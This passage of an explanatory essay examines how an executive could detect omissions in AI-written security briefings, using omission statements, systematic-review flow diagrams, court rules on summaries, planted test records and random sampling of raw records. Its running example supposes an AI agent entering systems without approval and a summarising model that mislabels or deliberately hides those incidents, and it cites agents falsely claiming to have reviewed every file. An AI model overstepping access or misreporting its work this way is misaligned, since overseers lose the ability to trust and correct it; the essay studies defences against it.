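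A chair that could open the incident records might do better than those judges. Even so, the page should keep the separate briefings and show contradictions word for word, with links to the records. Readers can then use the chair's summary as a guide to the differences.

### A second briefing about the twelve records

Suppose the second model reads the records correctly and writes that they contain no approval for the AI agent's access. This contradicts the words "approved maintenance" in version A, so an executive who sees both summaries has a reason to open one particular citation out of 20.

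In the earlier calculation, the executive opened the source with probability 0.12 and caught the error about 6% of the time. If a visible contradiction raised that probability to 0.5, the chance of catching the error would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 25%. But the second model might repeat the mistake. If it did so 60% of the time and contradicted version A otherwise, the overall chance would be 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 25%, or about 14%. The 0.5 and the 60% are guesses, since no study has measured them for briefings like this one. The gain would be smaller if agreement between the two pages made the executive less likely to check.

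The second briefing could help more with version B, which leaves out the AI agent. If the second briefing includes the twelve records, the executive learns of them without opening a link. The choice of developer matters most here, because a model that deliberately omitted incidents involving its own kind of agent would have a reason that a competitor's model might not share. The two models' omissions could therefore be less correlated for these records than for ordinary ones, though no experiment has tested this. The second model could still drop the records as routine maintenance, in which case the briefings would match and the executive would see no sign in either that the records exist.

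## Saying what a summary left out

Version B of the briefing never mentions the twelve records about the AI agent, and a second model's briefing may leave them out too. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) that an omitted fact leaves no text in the summary to examine. An interface therefore has nothing to attach a citation to.

A statement of what a summary left out gives the reader something to examine. Medical researchers and US courts have long had rules for summaries of material that most readers will never see, and some of those rules would also work for the briefing.

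### Four forms of omission statement

- A scope statement says what the system read and what it did not read.
- An exclusion count gives the number of records left out for each reason.
- An exclusion list names notable items that the summary doesn't mention.
- A coverage display is a chart, map or set of highlights that marks the parts of the source represented in the summary.

Suppose again that phishing, logins and equipment account for 3,700 of the 4,000 records. Version B leaves out the other 300. Staff flagged 16 of those, including the 12 about the AI agent. The model treated those 12 as routine maintenance. The table shows how each form might look if nobody gave its design much thought.

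| Form | Omission statement for version B | Does it reveal the twelve? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope statement | "The model read 3,870 of the week's 4,000 records. A filter had removed the other 130." | No |
| Exclusion count | "Excluded: 90 test alerts, 40 duplicates, 170 records of routine maintenance." | No |
| Exclusion list | "Left out for space: a stolen visitor badge and a faulty camera at the loading dock." | No |
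| Coverage display | A bar of 4,000 records, with 3,700 in blue and 300 in grey | Only as part of the grey area |

Every statement in the table is accurate, yet the executive still doesn't learn about the AI agent. Three of the forms would work much better if they used the staff flag, which the model can't change. The exclusion count could read "170 records of routine maintenance, 15 of them flagged by staff". An executive might well ask why staff had flagged routine maintenance, and twelve of those 15 records are about the AI agent. The exclusion list could contain every flagged record that the briefing doesn't cover, and twelve of its 16 lines would be about the agent. A coverage display limited to the 120 flagged records would show those twelve as 10% of the bar instead of 0.3%.

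The scope statement can't show that the twelve were left out, because the model did read them. It would help if the filter had removed them before they reached the model, or if a search tool had passed the model only 500 records. Software should write the statement from the log of what the model opened, because agents in the study by Smyth and colleagues often reported reviewing every file when they had not.

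### The flow diagram in systematic reviews

In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on a question, decide which ones qualify and combine the findings. A reader sees the conclusion and has to trust that the researchers didn't drop inconvenient studies. PRISMA, a set of reporting guidelines, is meant to make that selection visible. *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, which replaced a 2009 version, contains a 27-item checklist and a template for a flow diagram. Authors who follow the checklist specify their criteria for including and excluding studies and list every database, website and other source they searched.

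The flow diagram shows where the records came from, how many there were and what happened to them. According to *PRISMA2020*, a paper on software that draws these diagrams, the current template also includes the number of records removed before screening, such as duplicates and records that an automated tool had marked as ineligible. It also includes the number of full reports that the authors looked for but couldn't get.

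For version B, the same information would fit in five lines:

1. Records received: 4,000
2. Removed by a filter before the model read them: 130 (90 test alerts, 40 duplicates)
3. Read by the model: 3,870
4. Excluded by the model as routine maintenance: 170
5. Represented in the briefing: 3,700

The numbers in the diagram have to add up, so the model can't drop 170 records without a line accounting for them. The diagram also separates what the filter removed from what the model excluded, and the executive might trust one more than the other. *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen and Page, 2022) describes an extension that also recommends reporting the number of records from each source. If the AI agent's activity log never arrived, the executive would be alerted by a zero next to it in the briefing.

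But the numbers in a diagram can add up even when a reason it gives is wrong. To check a reason, readers need to know which items it applies to. *The Effectiveness of Conventional and Accelerated Methods of Orthodontic Traction and Alignment*, a review of treatments for canine teeth stuck in the palate, lists excluded studies with a reason for each. One reason is "Cohort study", and another is that the study included teeth stuck on the cheek side. A dentist who thinks the cohort study belongs in the review can look it up and object. The briefing could do the same by linking the "170" to the 170 records.

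Authors don't always fill in the templates they are given. *PRISMA2020* cites an assessment in which only half of systematic reviews had a flow diagram, and the diagrams were generally of low quality. *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review* compared 31 reviews in emergency medicine journals that used PRISMA 2020 with 100 that did not. Full search strategies appeared in 52% of one group and 51% of the other. If a security team only tells the model to include an omission statement, the statement may also be missing or poor, so it would be better to have software fill in the numbers.

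### The rule for summaries in US federal courts

Lawyers sometimes need to prove what thousands of invoices or emails contain, which is more than a jury can read. Rule 1006 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Courts, including the December 2024 amendments) lets a court accept a summary, chart or calculation instead, but the party offering it must let the other parties examine or copy the originals or duplicates at a reasonable time and place. The judge can also order that party to produce them in court.

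According to the committee note in *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content*, a summary may often be the only evidence about the summarized documents that the jury examines. The judge must therefore make sure that all parties have "a fair opportunity to evaluate the summary", and can exclude an inaccurate or argumentative summary if its harm would substantially outweigh its value as evidence.

Rule 1006 doesn't require anyone to say what the summary leaves out. Finding omissions is left to the opposing lawyer, who has the records and a strong motive to look. That lawyer can then use Rule 106 to put the missing material before the jury. Under that rule, reprinted in Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), a party who introduces part of a document may have to introduce any other part that in fairness belongs with it.

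An opposing lawyer can tell a jury what a summary left out, but nobody in the company does this for the executive. The company could give the job to an internal auditor who doesn't report to the team that runs the AI agent. The auditor would get the records before the Monday meeting and could add to the page a paragraph that nobody else may edit. Using the list of 16 flagged records that the briefing doesn't cover, the auditor could probably do this in less than an hour a week.

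### Reverse links and coverage maps

A reverse link leads from the source to the summary. In Traceable Text, the tool for medical notes, a reader can point to a passage in the note to highlight the matching phrase in the summary. The tool can also highlight every linked passage at once, but Kambhamettu and colleagues keep these highlights off by default to avoid disturbing ordinary reading. Readers therefore have to think to look for omissions.

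The study didn't test whether the reverse links help people find omissions. In the part where people read their own medical notes, two participants wanted to understand passages that the summary didn't address. Three participants asked for a way to select such passages and get a summary of them. These people were reading short notes about their own health, so they had a good reason to look at the source.

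Errors in the links also affect the reverse view. If a claim summarises two sentences but the tool links it to only one, the other looks omitted. The tool may also link a fabricated claim to the nearest available passage, which then looks covered.

For larger collections, Xu and colleagues built two kinds of map in their tool, Summary Verification Space. The first is the content map described earlier, which places each summary sentence at the weighted average position of its supporting documents. In the example given there, the cluster that the summary largely missed contained 26 of the collection's 60 articles. The second map arranges the documents by how closely they match the summary, with the best matches next to it.

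In a test comparing both maps with a plain list of documents, 18 people recruited through a university mailing list each used all three layouts. They did ten tasks per layout, with a different collection of 60 documents for each. All three layouts highlighted evidence in the same way.

| Layout | Average tasks correct (of 10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 6.33 | 12.3 minutes |
| Map by document content | 8.61 | 10.7 minutes |
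| Map by match with the summary | 8.61 | 8.2 minutes |

The largest gains were on tasks about the collection as a whole. The maps raised the share of people who correctly identified its topics by 72 to 78 percentage points, and the share who correctly estimated how many documents discussed a topic by 56 to 61 points. They made no significant difference to whether people found a claim that the documents didn't support.

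The researchers didn't ask people to find anything missing from the summary. In the closest task, people judged whether the summary discussed one topic more than others. They did better with the map arranged by document content than with the list, but the overall difference between the three layouts wasn't significant. The example of the 26 missing articles was the researchers' own demonstration.

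Those articles made up 43% of their collection, while the twelve records make up 0.3% of theirs. Twelve dots on a map of 4,000 would be easy to miss even if they formed their own group, and they might end up among the equipment records instead. The position of a summary sentence can also mislead. If the sentence draws on two distant groups of documents, its average position is somewhere between them, possibly on top of an unrelated third group.

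None of these studies gave readers a written omission statement and measured whether they noticed more gaps. The map experiment comes closest, and it suggests that people judge coverage better when they can see the whole collection. We can't tell from it whether an executive would read a line about 170 excluded records, or whether a neat table of exclusions would make the briefing seem more complete than it is.

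### Software that looks for omissions

A security team could also ask another AI model whether the briefing leaves anything out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. They had AI judges of eight different designs score the notes against the transcript. Depending on the design, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

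Rewording the question or having the judge vote several times didn't make detection good enough to use. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete notes. Another flagged 25% and 3%. Both did much better than asking "Is anything missing?", but they still missed most of the notes with omissions. Fox works for a company that evaluates AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, though his results show AI judges doing poorly.

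*AbsenceBench* (2025) had found a similar weakness in a simpler test, in which models had to identify text that researchers had removed from a document. Models did worse when less was missing, and substantially better when the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder. Nobody knows where to put the placeholder in a medical note, but every record in the briefing has a number, so software could give the checking model a list of all 4,000 with "not covered" beside 300 of them.

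OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues' tool for hospital summaries, learns what belongs in a summary from those that doctors wrote for 3,500 past hospital stays. For a new patient, it ranks the sentences in the record by how likely a doctor would be to include them, takes the top 100 and has a language model check whether the AI summary covers each one. This takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents per summary.

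Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one doctor confirmed 141 of the 250 as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71. When a language model ranked the sentences instead, the figures were 83 and 17. The doctors didn't read the full records, so the review can't show how many omissions the tool missed. They also saw no control sentences known not to be omissions, so it is unclear how readily they would have confirmed any sentence they were shown.

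A security team with years of briefings written by people could train a similar tool on them. It would probably do well on phishing and missing laptops. But if AI agents had never entered systems without permission before, no past briefing would mention such an incident, so the tool might rank the twelve records low.

### Who writes the omission statement

The main objection to omission statements is that the same system writes both the summary and the statement. If the model misread the twelve records as routine maintenance, it will describe them that way in the exclusion count. If it left them out deliberately, it can leave them out of the statement as well. It might also end the briefing with "No significant incidents were excluded", which is another claim without a source. The statement also can't cover everything, because describing all 300 excluded records would make it longer than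 the briefing.

Length is the easier problem to solve, because the statement doesn't have to treat every exclusion alike. It can give the total of 300, describe each of the 16 that staff flagged in one line, and link to the rest. The problem of who writes the statement has three partial solutions.

If every sentence in the briefing cites its records, a simple program can check those citations against the full list and count the records that were never cited. The model has no part in this step, so any record it leaves out is still counted.

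A total could still hide a flagged record. Suppose version B said "Equipment incidents were in line with last week" and cited 900 records, including the twelve. The program would count all twelve as covered. It should therefore distinguish records the briefing describes from those it only includes in a total, and also list any flagged records in the second group. Where possible, the reasons for exclusion should come from fields on the incident form, and the page should label any reason supplied by a model.

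**Rules fixed in advance.** Before the week begins, the company can decide which incidents are material, or important enough that the briefing must mention them. One rule might be to list every case in which a person or program entered a system and the form names no approver, however few there are. A program can apply this rule to the form without reading the free text. It would pick out the twelve cases even if the model labeled them maintenance and staff had forgotten to flag them.

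Written rules also make models' judgments of importance more consistent. In the study by Fox and colleagues, two AI models that graded the importance of the same medical details without a written standard agreed at 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with a written standard agreed at 0.66. The two comparisons used different models and different details, which may account for some of the difference. But any fixed rule covers only what its writers thought of. For example, a company that wrote its rules before it had AI agents might have a rule that covers only employees and contractors.

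The security team can add test records to the 4,000 source records and check whether they appear in the briefing. This tests the summarising system, whereas planting errors in a summary tests the reader. The team knows the right answer because it wrote the test records.

If the model omits a certain kind of incident 20% of the time, five separate test incidents a week would reveal at least one omission in 67% of weeks (1 − 0.8⁵). Showing that omissions are rare takes longer. If 60 test incidents in a row appear in the briefing, the team can be about 95% confident that the model omits fewer than one in twenty of that kind. Both calculations assume that omissions are independent. Five near-identical records about one incident would count as one test, since the model would probably keep or drop them together.

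None of the studies above tried this with a working summary. The method of Karkehabadi and colleagues comes closest. They changed one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measured how much this lowered the probability that a language model gave the existing summary. The probability should fall more for a summary that contains the fact than for one that omits it. Given one summary of each kind, the method ranked them correctly about 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. But merely rewording the fact also changed the probability, and adjusting for this lowered the accuracy to between 59% and 62%. Someone also has to choose which fact to test, so the method can't find an omission that nobody suspected.

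Test records are simpler to interpret, but they have to be realistic, because a model that deliberately omits incidents could include the ones that look like tests and drop the real ones. Old incidents with changed names and dates would be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. The team should also run the test on a copy of the week's records, so that the executive doesn't call someone about a break-in that never happened.

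## Leaders who read unfiltered samples

Any check for omissions starts with a decision about what to look for. A security team that has never had trouble with AI agents probably won't write a rule or plant test records about them. If the executive also reads some of the week's raw records every Monday, whatever the briefing covers, they may come across an incident that nobody thought to ask about.

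Some well-known leaders have made a habit of reading source material themselves. Barack Obama read ten letters a day from the public, Jeff Bezos read emails from Amazon's customers, and Winston Churchill read intercepted enemy messages. Who chose the items largely determined what each leader could learn from them.

### Obama's ten letters

On his second day in office, Obama asked the White House mail room for ten "unvetted" letters a day, the reporter Eli Saslow told The Diane Rehm Show (2011). Saslow, who wrote a book about the letters, said almost everything else on the president's desk had first passed through a staff secretary and senior advisers. Visitors were little help because they got nervous and held back their criticism.

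Staff vetted the letters carefully. In a video by The White House (2009), Mike Kelleher, who ran the correspondence office, said he asked whether a message was representative of the mail, whether it reflected something in the news and whether it was compelling. He then picked ten. Fiona Reeves, who later had the same job, told the podcast 99% Invisible that she chose from the 200 to 400 messages her team passed on each day. She looked for a range of places and writing styles, considered where the president was about to travel, and made sure he saw both sides of a topic such as guns.

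The White House received about 20,000 letters and emails a day, according to NPR's *Ten Letters* (2011), so Obama saw one in 2,000. At that rate, a reader would see two of the week's incident records.

The letters did avoid the most important filter. Reeves said that everyone with a stake in a policy memo could add to it before the president saw it. A letter went through only two people, a volunteer and Reeves herself, so an official would have found it hard to keep a letter about their failing programme out of the folder.

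Some letters had visible effects. *Dear President Obama* (2009), a report by ABC News, describes one from a woman in Arizona whose family had made every mortgage payment but was running out of money. They had learned they couldn't renegotiate the loan unless they first fell behind. Obama had the letter copied to his financial team before a speech on housing. Saslow told NPR that a letter from a gay man who had been bullied as a boy, and about half a dozen similar ones, helped convince Obama to record a video for young people in the same position.

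The best-known letter came from Natoma Canfield, who could no longer afford her health insurance. Obama later wrote to her that she had helped him pass his healthcare bill. He was already campaigning for reform, so her letter probably changed his arguments more than his goals. His habit of reading letters was also good publicity, as CJR's *To America, With Love, Signed Barack Obama* (2009) pointed out when newspapers first described it.

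Leaders can also bias their own samples. Saslow told NPR that Richard Nixon once grew so tired of criticism that he told his mail staff to send him only letters that agreed with him.

### Bezos and the helpline

NZ Herald reported that Bezos told a leadership conference he saw most of the emails customers sent to his public address and forwarded the ones that made him curious. He often added only a question mark. According to SmartCompany, the question mark meant "Why is this happening?", and the manager who received it had to drop everything, solve the problem and report back. Managers therefore received only the emails that Bezos picked from customers who had chosen to write.

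In Bezos's best-known example, customers were complaining about long waits on Amazon's helpline, while the figures presented in meetings showed waits of under 60 seconds (Fortune, 2023). Bezos called the number during a meeting, with the head of customer service in the room, and waited more than ten minutes. He said the company had been measuring the wrong thing and that the call led it to start measuring correctly.

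The story is Bezos's recollection, and a single call is weak evidence about an average, because he could have hit a rare ten-minute wait. But the complaints had already suggested that long waits were common, and the call gave everyone in the room a reason to find out how the department had arrived at its figure.

Bezos draws a similar lesson in LADbible's *'Uncomfortable' moment Jeff Bezos phoned Amazon customer service during meeting*. He says that when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, but that this is a reason to examine the data rather than just follow the anecdotes. He adds that people have usually measured the wrong thing rather than made mistakes collecting the data. The dashboard figure of "98% of incidents resolved" also measures the wrong thing, because it counts records that closed automatically after 48 hours without a reply.

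### Churchill's intercepts

Churchill's habit of reading intercepts is harder to assess. History Commons describes a file from 1940 to 1945 that is mostly his correspondence with British commanders about the contents of intercepted German, French and Japanese communications. He could compare a general's account of a battle with the enemy's reports of it. The file also contains summaries, and no prime minister could have read every intercept, so someone must have selected them. The description gives no selection rule and doesn't identify a decision that his reading changed.

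Intercepts have one advantage over letters to a president, which is that the officers who sent them didn't expect Churchill to read them and so didn't choose their words for him. Incident records are somewhere in between. Most are routine notes for colleagues, but an employee who knows that the executive reads 20 of them every Monday may start to write more carefully or defensively.

### Random, curated and complaint-driven samples

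All three leaders received material that had bypassed at least some of the people who normally reported to them, but none received a random sample. The table shows how the different kinds of sample would work for the security briefing.

| Kind of sample | Who or what chooses | Example | Would it include the AI agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random-number generator | 50 of the 4,000 records | By chance, depending on how many records the executive reads |
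| Staff-curated | A person applying a rule | Ten records that the head of security considers important | Yes, if the head of security recognises the problem |
| Complaint-driven | People who decide to write | Emails from employees about security problems | Only if someone noticed the agent and objected |

A sample drawn from complaints works well for a helpline, because callers notice when they have waited ten minutes, but it would be a poor way to catch an AI agent that opens a system, looks around and leaves without disturbing anyone.

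Curated samples can include rare and serious cases that a small random sample would almost certainly miss, but they can't show how common anything is. Obama's staff aimed to make half of his letters critical, according to The Diane Rehm Show's summary of the interview, so that share didn't show how much of the mail was critical. To measure proportions, Reeves's team separately took a random sample of each day's email, tallied the topics and the opinions for and against, and sent the results to staff across the White House.

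### How many records the executive would have to read

Suppose the executive reads 50 of the 4,000 records, chosen at random, which leaves 3,950 unread. The first of the twelve records about the AI agent is among the unread ones with probability 3,950/4,000. If it is, the second is also unread with probability 3,949/3,999, and so on through all twelve:

P(miss all twelve) = 3,950/4,000 × 3,949/3,999 × … × 3,939/3,989 = 0.86

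The chance of reading at least one of the twelve is therefore 14%. A simpler formula, (1 − n/4,000)¹², closely approximates the chance of missing all twelve after reading n records. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.1, so n = 4,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/12)), or about 700 records.

The executive can do much better by sampling from a smaller group that contains the twelve. The third row of the table below applies to version B, which doesn't cover 300 of the records. Reading times assume two minutes per record.

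| Records read | Drawn at random from | Chance of finding at least one of the twelve | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All 4,000 records | 14% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 700 | All 4,000 records | 90% | 23 hours 20 minutes |
| 20 | The 300 records that version B leaves out | 57% | 40 minutes |
| 20 | The 120 records that staff flagged | 90% | 40 minutes |
| 5 | The 31 flagged records that closed automatically | 93% | 10 minutes |

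The last row looks best, but someone would have to suspect automatic closures before thinking to sample them. Reading 20 flagged records requires no such suspicion, and on average two of them would be about the AI agent.

A small random sample of all the records is more useful for problems that persist. If the agent caused twelve incidents every week, an executive who read 50 random records each Monday would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one within 15 weeks. That might be soon enough to catch a badly designed form, but it is a long time to leave an AI agent entering systems without permission.

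In the earlier calculation for version A, the citation gave the executive a 6% chance of catching the false sentence. If the executive always reads the 20 flagged records, and the chances of noticing the problem and acting on it stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the chance of a catch is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 57%. Because the sample doesn't depend on what the briefing contains, the chance is the same for version B, where citations offer no chance of a catch. The 0.7 is still a guess, and an executive who reads a record without the words "approved maintenance" in mind might be less likely to notice a missing approval.

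### When the sample contains nothing alarming

Suppose the executive reads 50 random records and finds nothing about AI agents. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, called the rule of three. If n random records contain no case of some kind, we can be 95% confident that such cases make up less than about 3/n of the whole.

To see why, let p be the true share of these cases. The chance that n random records contain none is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

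For 50 records the limit is 6%, or 240 of the week's 4,000. An executive who found no sign of an AI agent in 50 records would have good evidence against a widespread problem, but couldn't rule out 200 incidents and would have almost no evidence against twelve. Under the rule, lowering the limit to twelve records, or 0.3%, takes a sample of 1,000. An exact calculation gives about 880, because a sample that large covers a good part of the list.

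### Who draws the sample

The 90% figure for flagged records depends on staff flagging them honestly. Preventing a language model from changing the flags stops it from interfering with the sample, but doesn't stop the staff who set them. A team that runs the AI agent and also handles its incident records has a reason to leave those records unflagged.

Suppose the team removes the flag from ten of the twelve records about the agent. The pool now has 110 flagged records, including only two of the twelve, and an executive who reads 20 has a 33% chance of finding at least one. The team could get nearly the same result by flagging too much. If it adds 480 trivial records to the original 120, the chance falls to 34%, although all twelve records are still in the pool. The second approach is harder to criticise because the team can say it was being cautious.

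Someone other than the people and systems reported on should therefore draw the sample. An internal auditor could do it in a few minutes with a random-number generator and the ticketing system's list of incident numbers. The auditor should draw the numbers only after the week's records are locked, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen ones. Records that are dull, unfinished or hard to understand should stay in the sample, because anyone allowed to replace them would be choosing what the executive reads.

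The auditor should also include some unflagged records. If the executive reads 30 of them and finds none that should have been flagged, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the share of missed flags at 10%, or 388 of the 3,880 unflagged records. After ten such weeks, the executive would have read 300 unflagged records without finding a missed flag, and the limit would fall to 1%, provided the staff's flagging had not changed.

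Even a perfectly drawn sample from the incident list will miss any activity by the AI agent that never produced an incident record.

### Random samples of AI agents' records

People who evaluate AI agents have the executive's problem on a larger scale. To check the Hugging Face transcripts, METR used a random sample of 100 messages, less than 0.15% of the material on the agents' message board. That was enough to show that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was missing most of the agents involved.

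The sample allowed only rough estimates. The 15 messages about the attack put the true share of such messages between about 9% and 24%. METR could find the agents behind only three of the 15, so the set could have covered anywhere from 4% to 48% of the agents behind such messages.

AI agents picked out transcript sections for METR's investigators, so those sections were a filtered sample. They were probably more interesting than random sections, but the investigators could not learn from them what the agents had overlooked.

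Reading some transcripts by hand can also expose faults in an automated search, which lets evaluators correct the search for all the transcripts. For example, reading by hand revealed refusals that Dubois and colleagues' keywords had missed.

Random reading is much less useful for finding rare misconduct. If one transcript in 1,000 contains an attempt to deceive, someone who reads 50 has about a 5% chance of opening one that does. They also have to recognise the attempt, possibly in a transcript hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

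### What happened when hospital managers visited the wards

Nobody has run an experiment on leaders who read raw records. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where many senior managers visit the wards to watch the work and ask staff about safety instead of relying on reports.

Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested such a programme in a randomised trial. They recruited 92 randomly selected US hospitals and randomly assigned 24 of them to run the programme for 18 months from January 2005. The programme worked in cycles of about three months, each devoted to one area, such as intensive care:

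1. Four senior managers each spent between 30 minutes and two hours watching a different person or process.
2. Managers held an open meeting where staff could raise safety concerns.
3. Managers and staff met to decide which problems to deal with and who would be responsible.
4. They worked on those problems and told staff what had changed.

Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in areas with the programme and stayed at 3.8 in the comparison hospitals. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size, Tucker and Singer found that the programme lowered ratings by 0.17 points, a small but statistically significant effect. In most areas, the managers had done what the programme asked. About 91% of areas had at least one visit, and the average area identified 19 problems and acted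 on 11.

These ratings are opinions, which Tucker and Singer used partly because hospitals would not share data on safety incidents. Only 39% of the staff surveyed responded to the second survey, and four of the 24 hospitals did not complete the programme. Nurses who had just listed their ward's hazards for a senior manager might also have rated safety lower because they were more aware of the hazards, even if the ward was no more dangerous.

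Results varied widely between areas. Ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy ones, such as buying a cart so that protective equipment didn't have to sit on patients' tables. An area where this share was 27 percentage points higher would be expected to gain about 0.27 points more. The paper's text gives 1.0 points, but its regression table implies that figure only for a rise from 0% to 100%. Solving the most serious problems made no significant difference. Areas did better when a senior manager was personally responsible for getting problems solved.

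Tucker and Singer conclude that the visits helped only when they led to action. The trial supports this less firmly than its main result, because the researchers did not randomly assign which areas would solve easy problems or put a senior manager in charge. The finding about easy problems also comes from only 24 areas in eight hospitals.

Tucker and Singer summarise earlier studies of safety rounds, which also had mixed results. In one study of seven hospitals, only two kept up the visits for three years. Staff opinion of safety improved in those two, but the study did not report results for the other five. At a Veterans Affairs hospital, opinion worsened in two units that had visits and improved or stayed the same in two that didn't. Another study found improvement only among staff who had taken part in a visit.

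Singer later said in Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges* that managers who ask about problems and then do nothing create a "negative spiral". An executive who reads records alone runs less risk of this, because the staff don't know what the executive has read. The risk returns when the executive sends records back with questions, so each question needs someone responsible for answering it, as Bezos's question-mark emails had.

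Harvard School of Public Health's *'Management by Walking Around' programs in hospitals may do more harm* advises organisations to act on the problems they already know about instead of collecting reports they can't act on. This also applies to the security team. Staff flagged 120 records in the week and recorded a fix for only 38. Before asking for a larger sample, the executive might do more good by finding out what happened to the other 82.

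### Vivid cases and counts

A leader who reads individual cases may give them too much weight. An executive who reads a vivid account of one stolen laptop, for example, might spend too much on locks. Saslow said the letters sometimes affected Obama more than his policy briefings did. Obama's chief of staff, quoted in CJR, had seen him interrupt policy advisers in meetings to read them a letter. People mostly write to a president when they are in trouble, so reading ten letters a night gave Obama a bleak picture of the country. Some aides worried that the habit wasn't good for him.

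Leaders can't tell from one case in a small random sample whether the company has an isolated incident or a serious pattern. If one of 50 random records is about an AI agent, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 10.7%, or between 2 and roughly 430 of the week's 4,000 records. A sample of flagged records is even less suitable for judging how common the problem is, because about one in ten of those records would be about the AI agent, compared with only three in a thousand overall.

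But a single case can show that a kind of problem exists, and an executive who reads version B doesn't learn that. Similarly, the letter from Arizona couldn't show how many families were affected, but it described a rule that required a family to miss payments before it could get help. A table of missed payments would have left out the family in the letter, because it had not missed any. Once Obama's advisers knew about the rule, they could look for figures on how many people it affected.

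I find the reply convincing as long as the executive treats a surprising record as a question to answer with a count.

 The two kinds of evidence then do different jobs: the sample turns up categories that the summary lacks, and the count measures them.

For example, an executive might read 20 flagged records and find two that describe an AI agent opening systems with no approval on the form. An auditor then searches all 4,000 records for the agent's name and for blank approval fields, and finds twelve matches. Reading those twelve would take only a few minutes, and running the same search on the previous week's records would show whether the problem is new.

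## How often readers check, and what makes them check more

The earlier calculation for version A used an assumed probability of 0.12 that the executive opens the citation behind the false sentence. In logs from websites and AI tools, the rate at which people open sources ranges from well under 1% to about 12%. Studies measure this rate differently, for example per page view, per answer or per report, so a higher percentage doesn't always mean more checking.

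### Wikipedia and Google

Wikipedia provides a baseline from before AI summaries. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged how readers of the English edition used references over four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of views of pages that had one. The rate was 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile. Of the 24 million web addresses that Wikipedia cited, 93% got no clicks in that time.

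By far the most common way desktop readers used a citation was to hold the pointer over its footnote number, which brings up the reference in a small box. They opened references much less often.

Readers clicked references more often on short articles and on articles of lower quality. Piccardi and colleagues infer that readers turn to references mainly when the article lacks the information they want. If so, many of the clicks came from readers looking for more material, and the share of views in which someone checked a statement was even lower than the share with a click.

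The best figures for Google come from the Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used browsing data from March 2025 for 900 US adults who had agreed to let Pew track it. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above the search results with links to its sources. People clicked on one of those links in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

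Nobody assigned people to see a summary, so the study can't show that the summaries caused the drop from 15% to 8%. Long searches and questions were more likely to produce a summary, and people may behave differently after such searches. The drop remained when the researchers adjusted for these features.

The 1% is also approximate. It could be too low because it counts only the first three sources in each summary, and only clicks that led straight from the search page to the source. The researchers collected the summaries by running the searches again in April, by which time some may have cited other pages. The figure could also be too high. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) explains that if a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, a click on either counted towards the summary.

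People also differed in how readily they clicked. In the statistical model of clicks on ordinary results, someone one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to what a particular executive will do.

### People with a reason to check

Researchers who use an AI tool for their work have more reason to look at sources than most people searching Google. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI, covering 258,935 queries from February to August 2025. One of Asta's two tools answers a question with a report in several sections. Clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts from the cited paper and a link to its page.

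Users followed a link to a paper in 5.5% of the reports that a language model had rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it had rated as low quality. These figures leave out people who read only the excerpts. The rate of clicking to see the excerpts was 27% higher, in relative terms, on users' fourth query than on their first. Haddad and colleagues think users learn with experience that they can verify claims this way. People who return for a fourth query may also have been more interested in sources from the start, which could explain some of the rise.

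Experience had the opposite effect in Asta's other tool, which lists relevant papers with a short AI summary of each. Clicks on the papers fell by 24% over the same period, probably because the list often gave users enough information.

A click doesn't reliably signal doubt, since Wikipedia's readers clicked more on poor articles, while Asta's users clicked more on good reports. A manager therefore can't tell from the briefing's click log which sentences the executive distrusted.

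In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates in Hong Kong use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. The researchers didn't mention the references to them. Students used references most with ChatGPT, where the rates were about 22% for hovering (holding the pointer over a reference) and 12% for clicking. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether these are shares of answers or of references. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often agreed with an answer without having looked at any source. Twelve students are too few for a precise rate, but the study shows that asking people to judge accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will open the sources.

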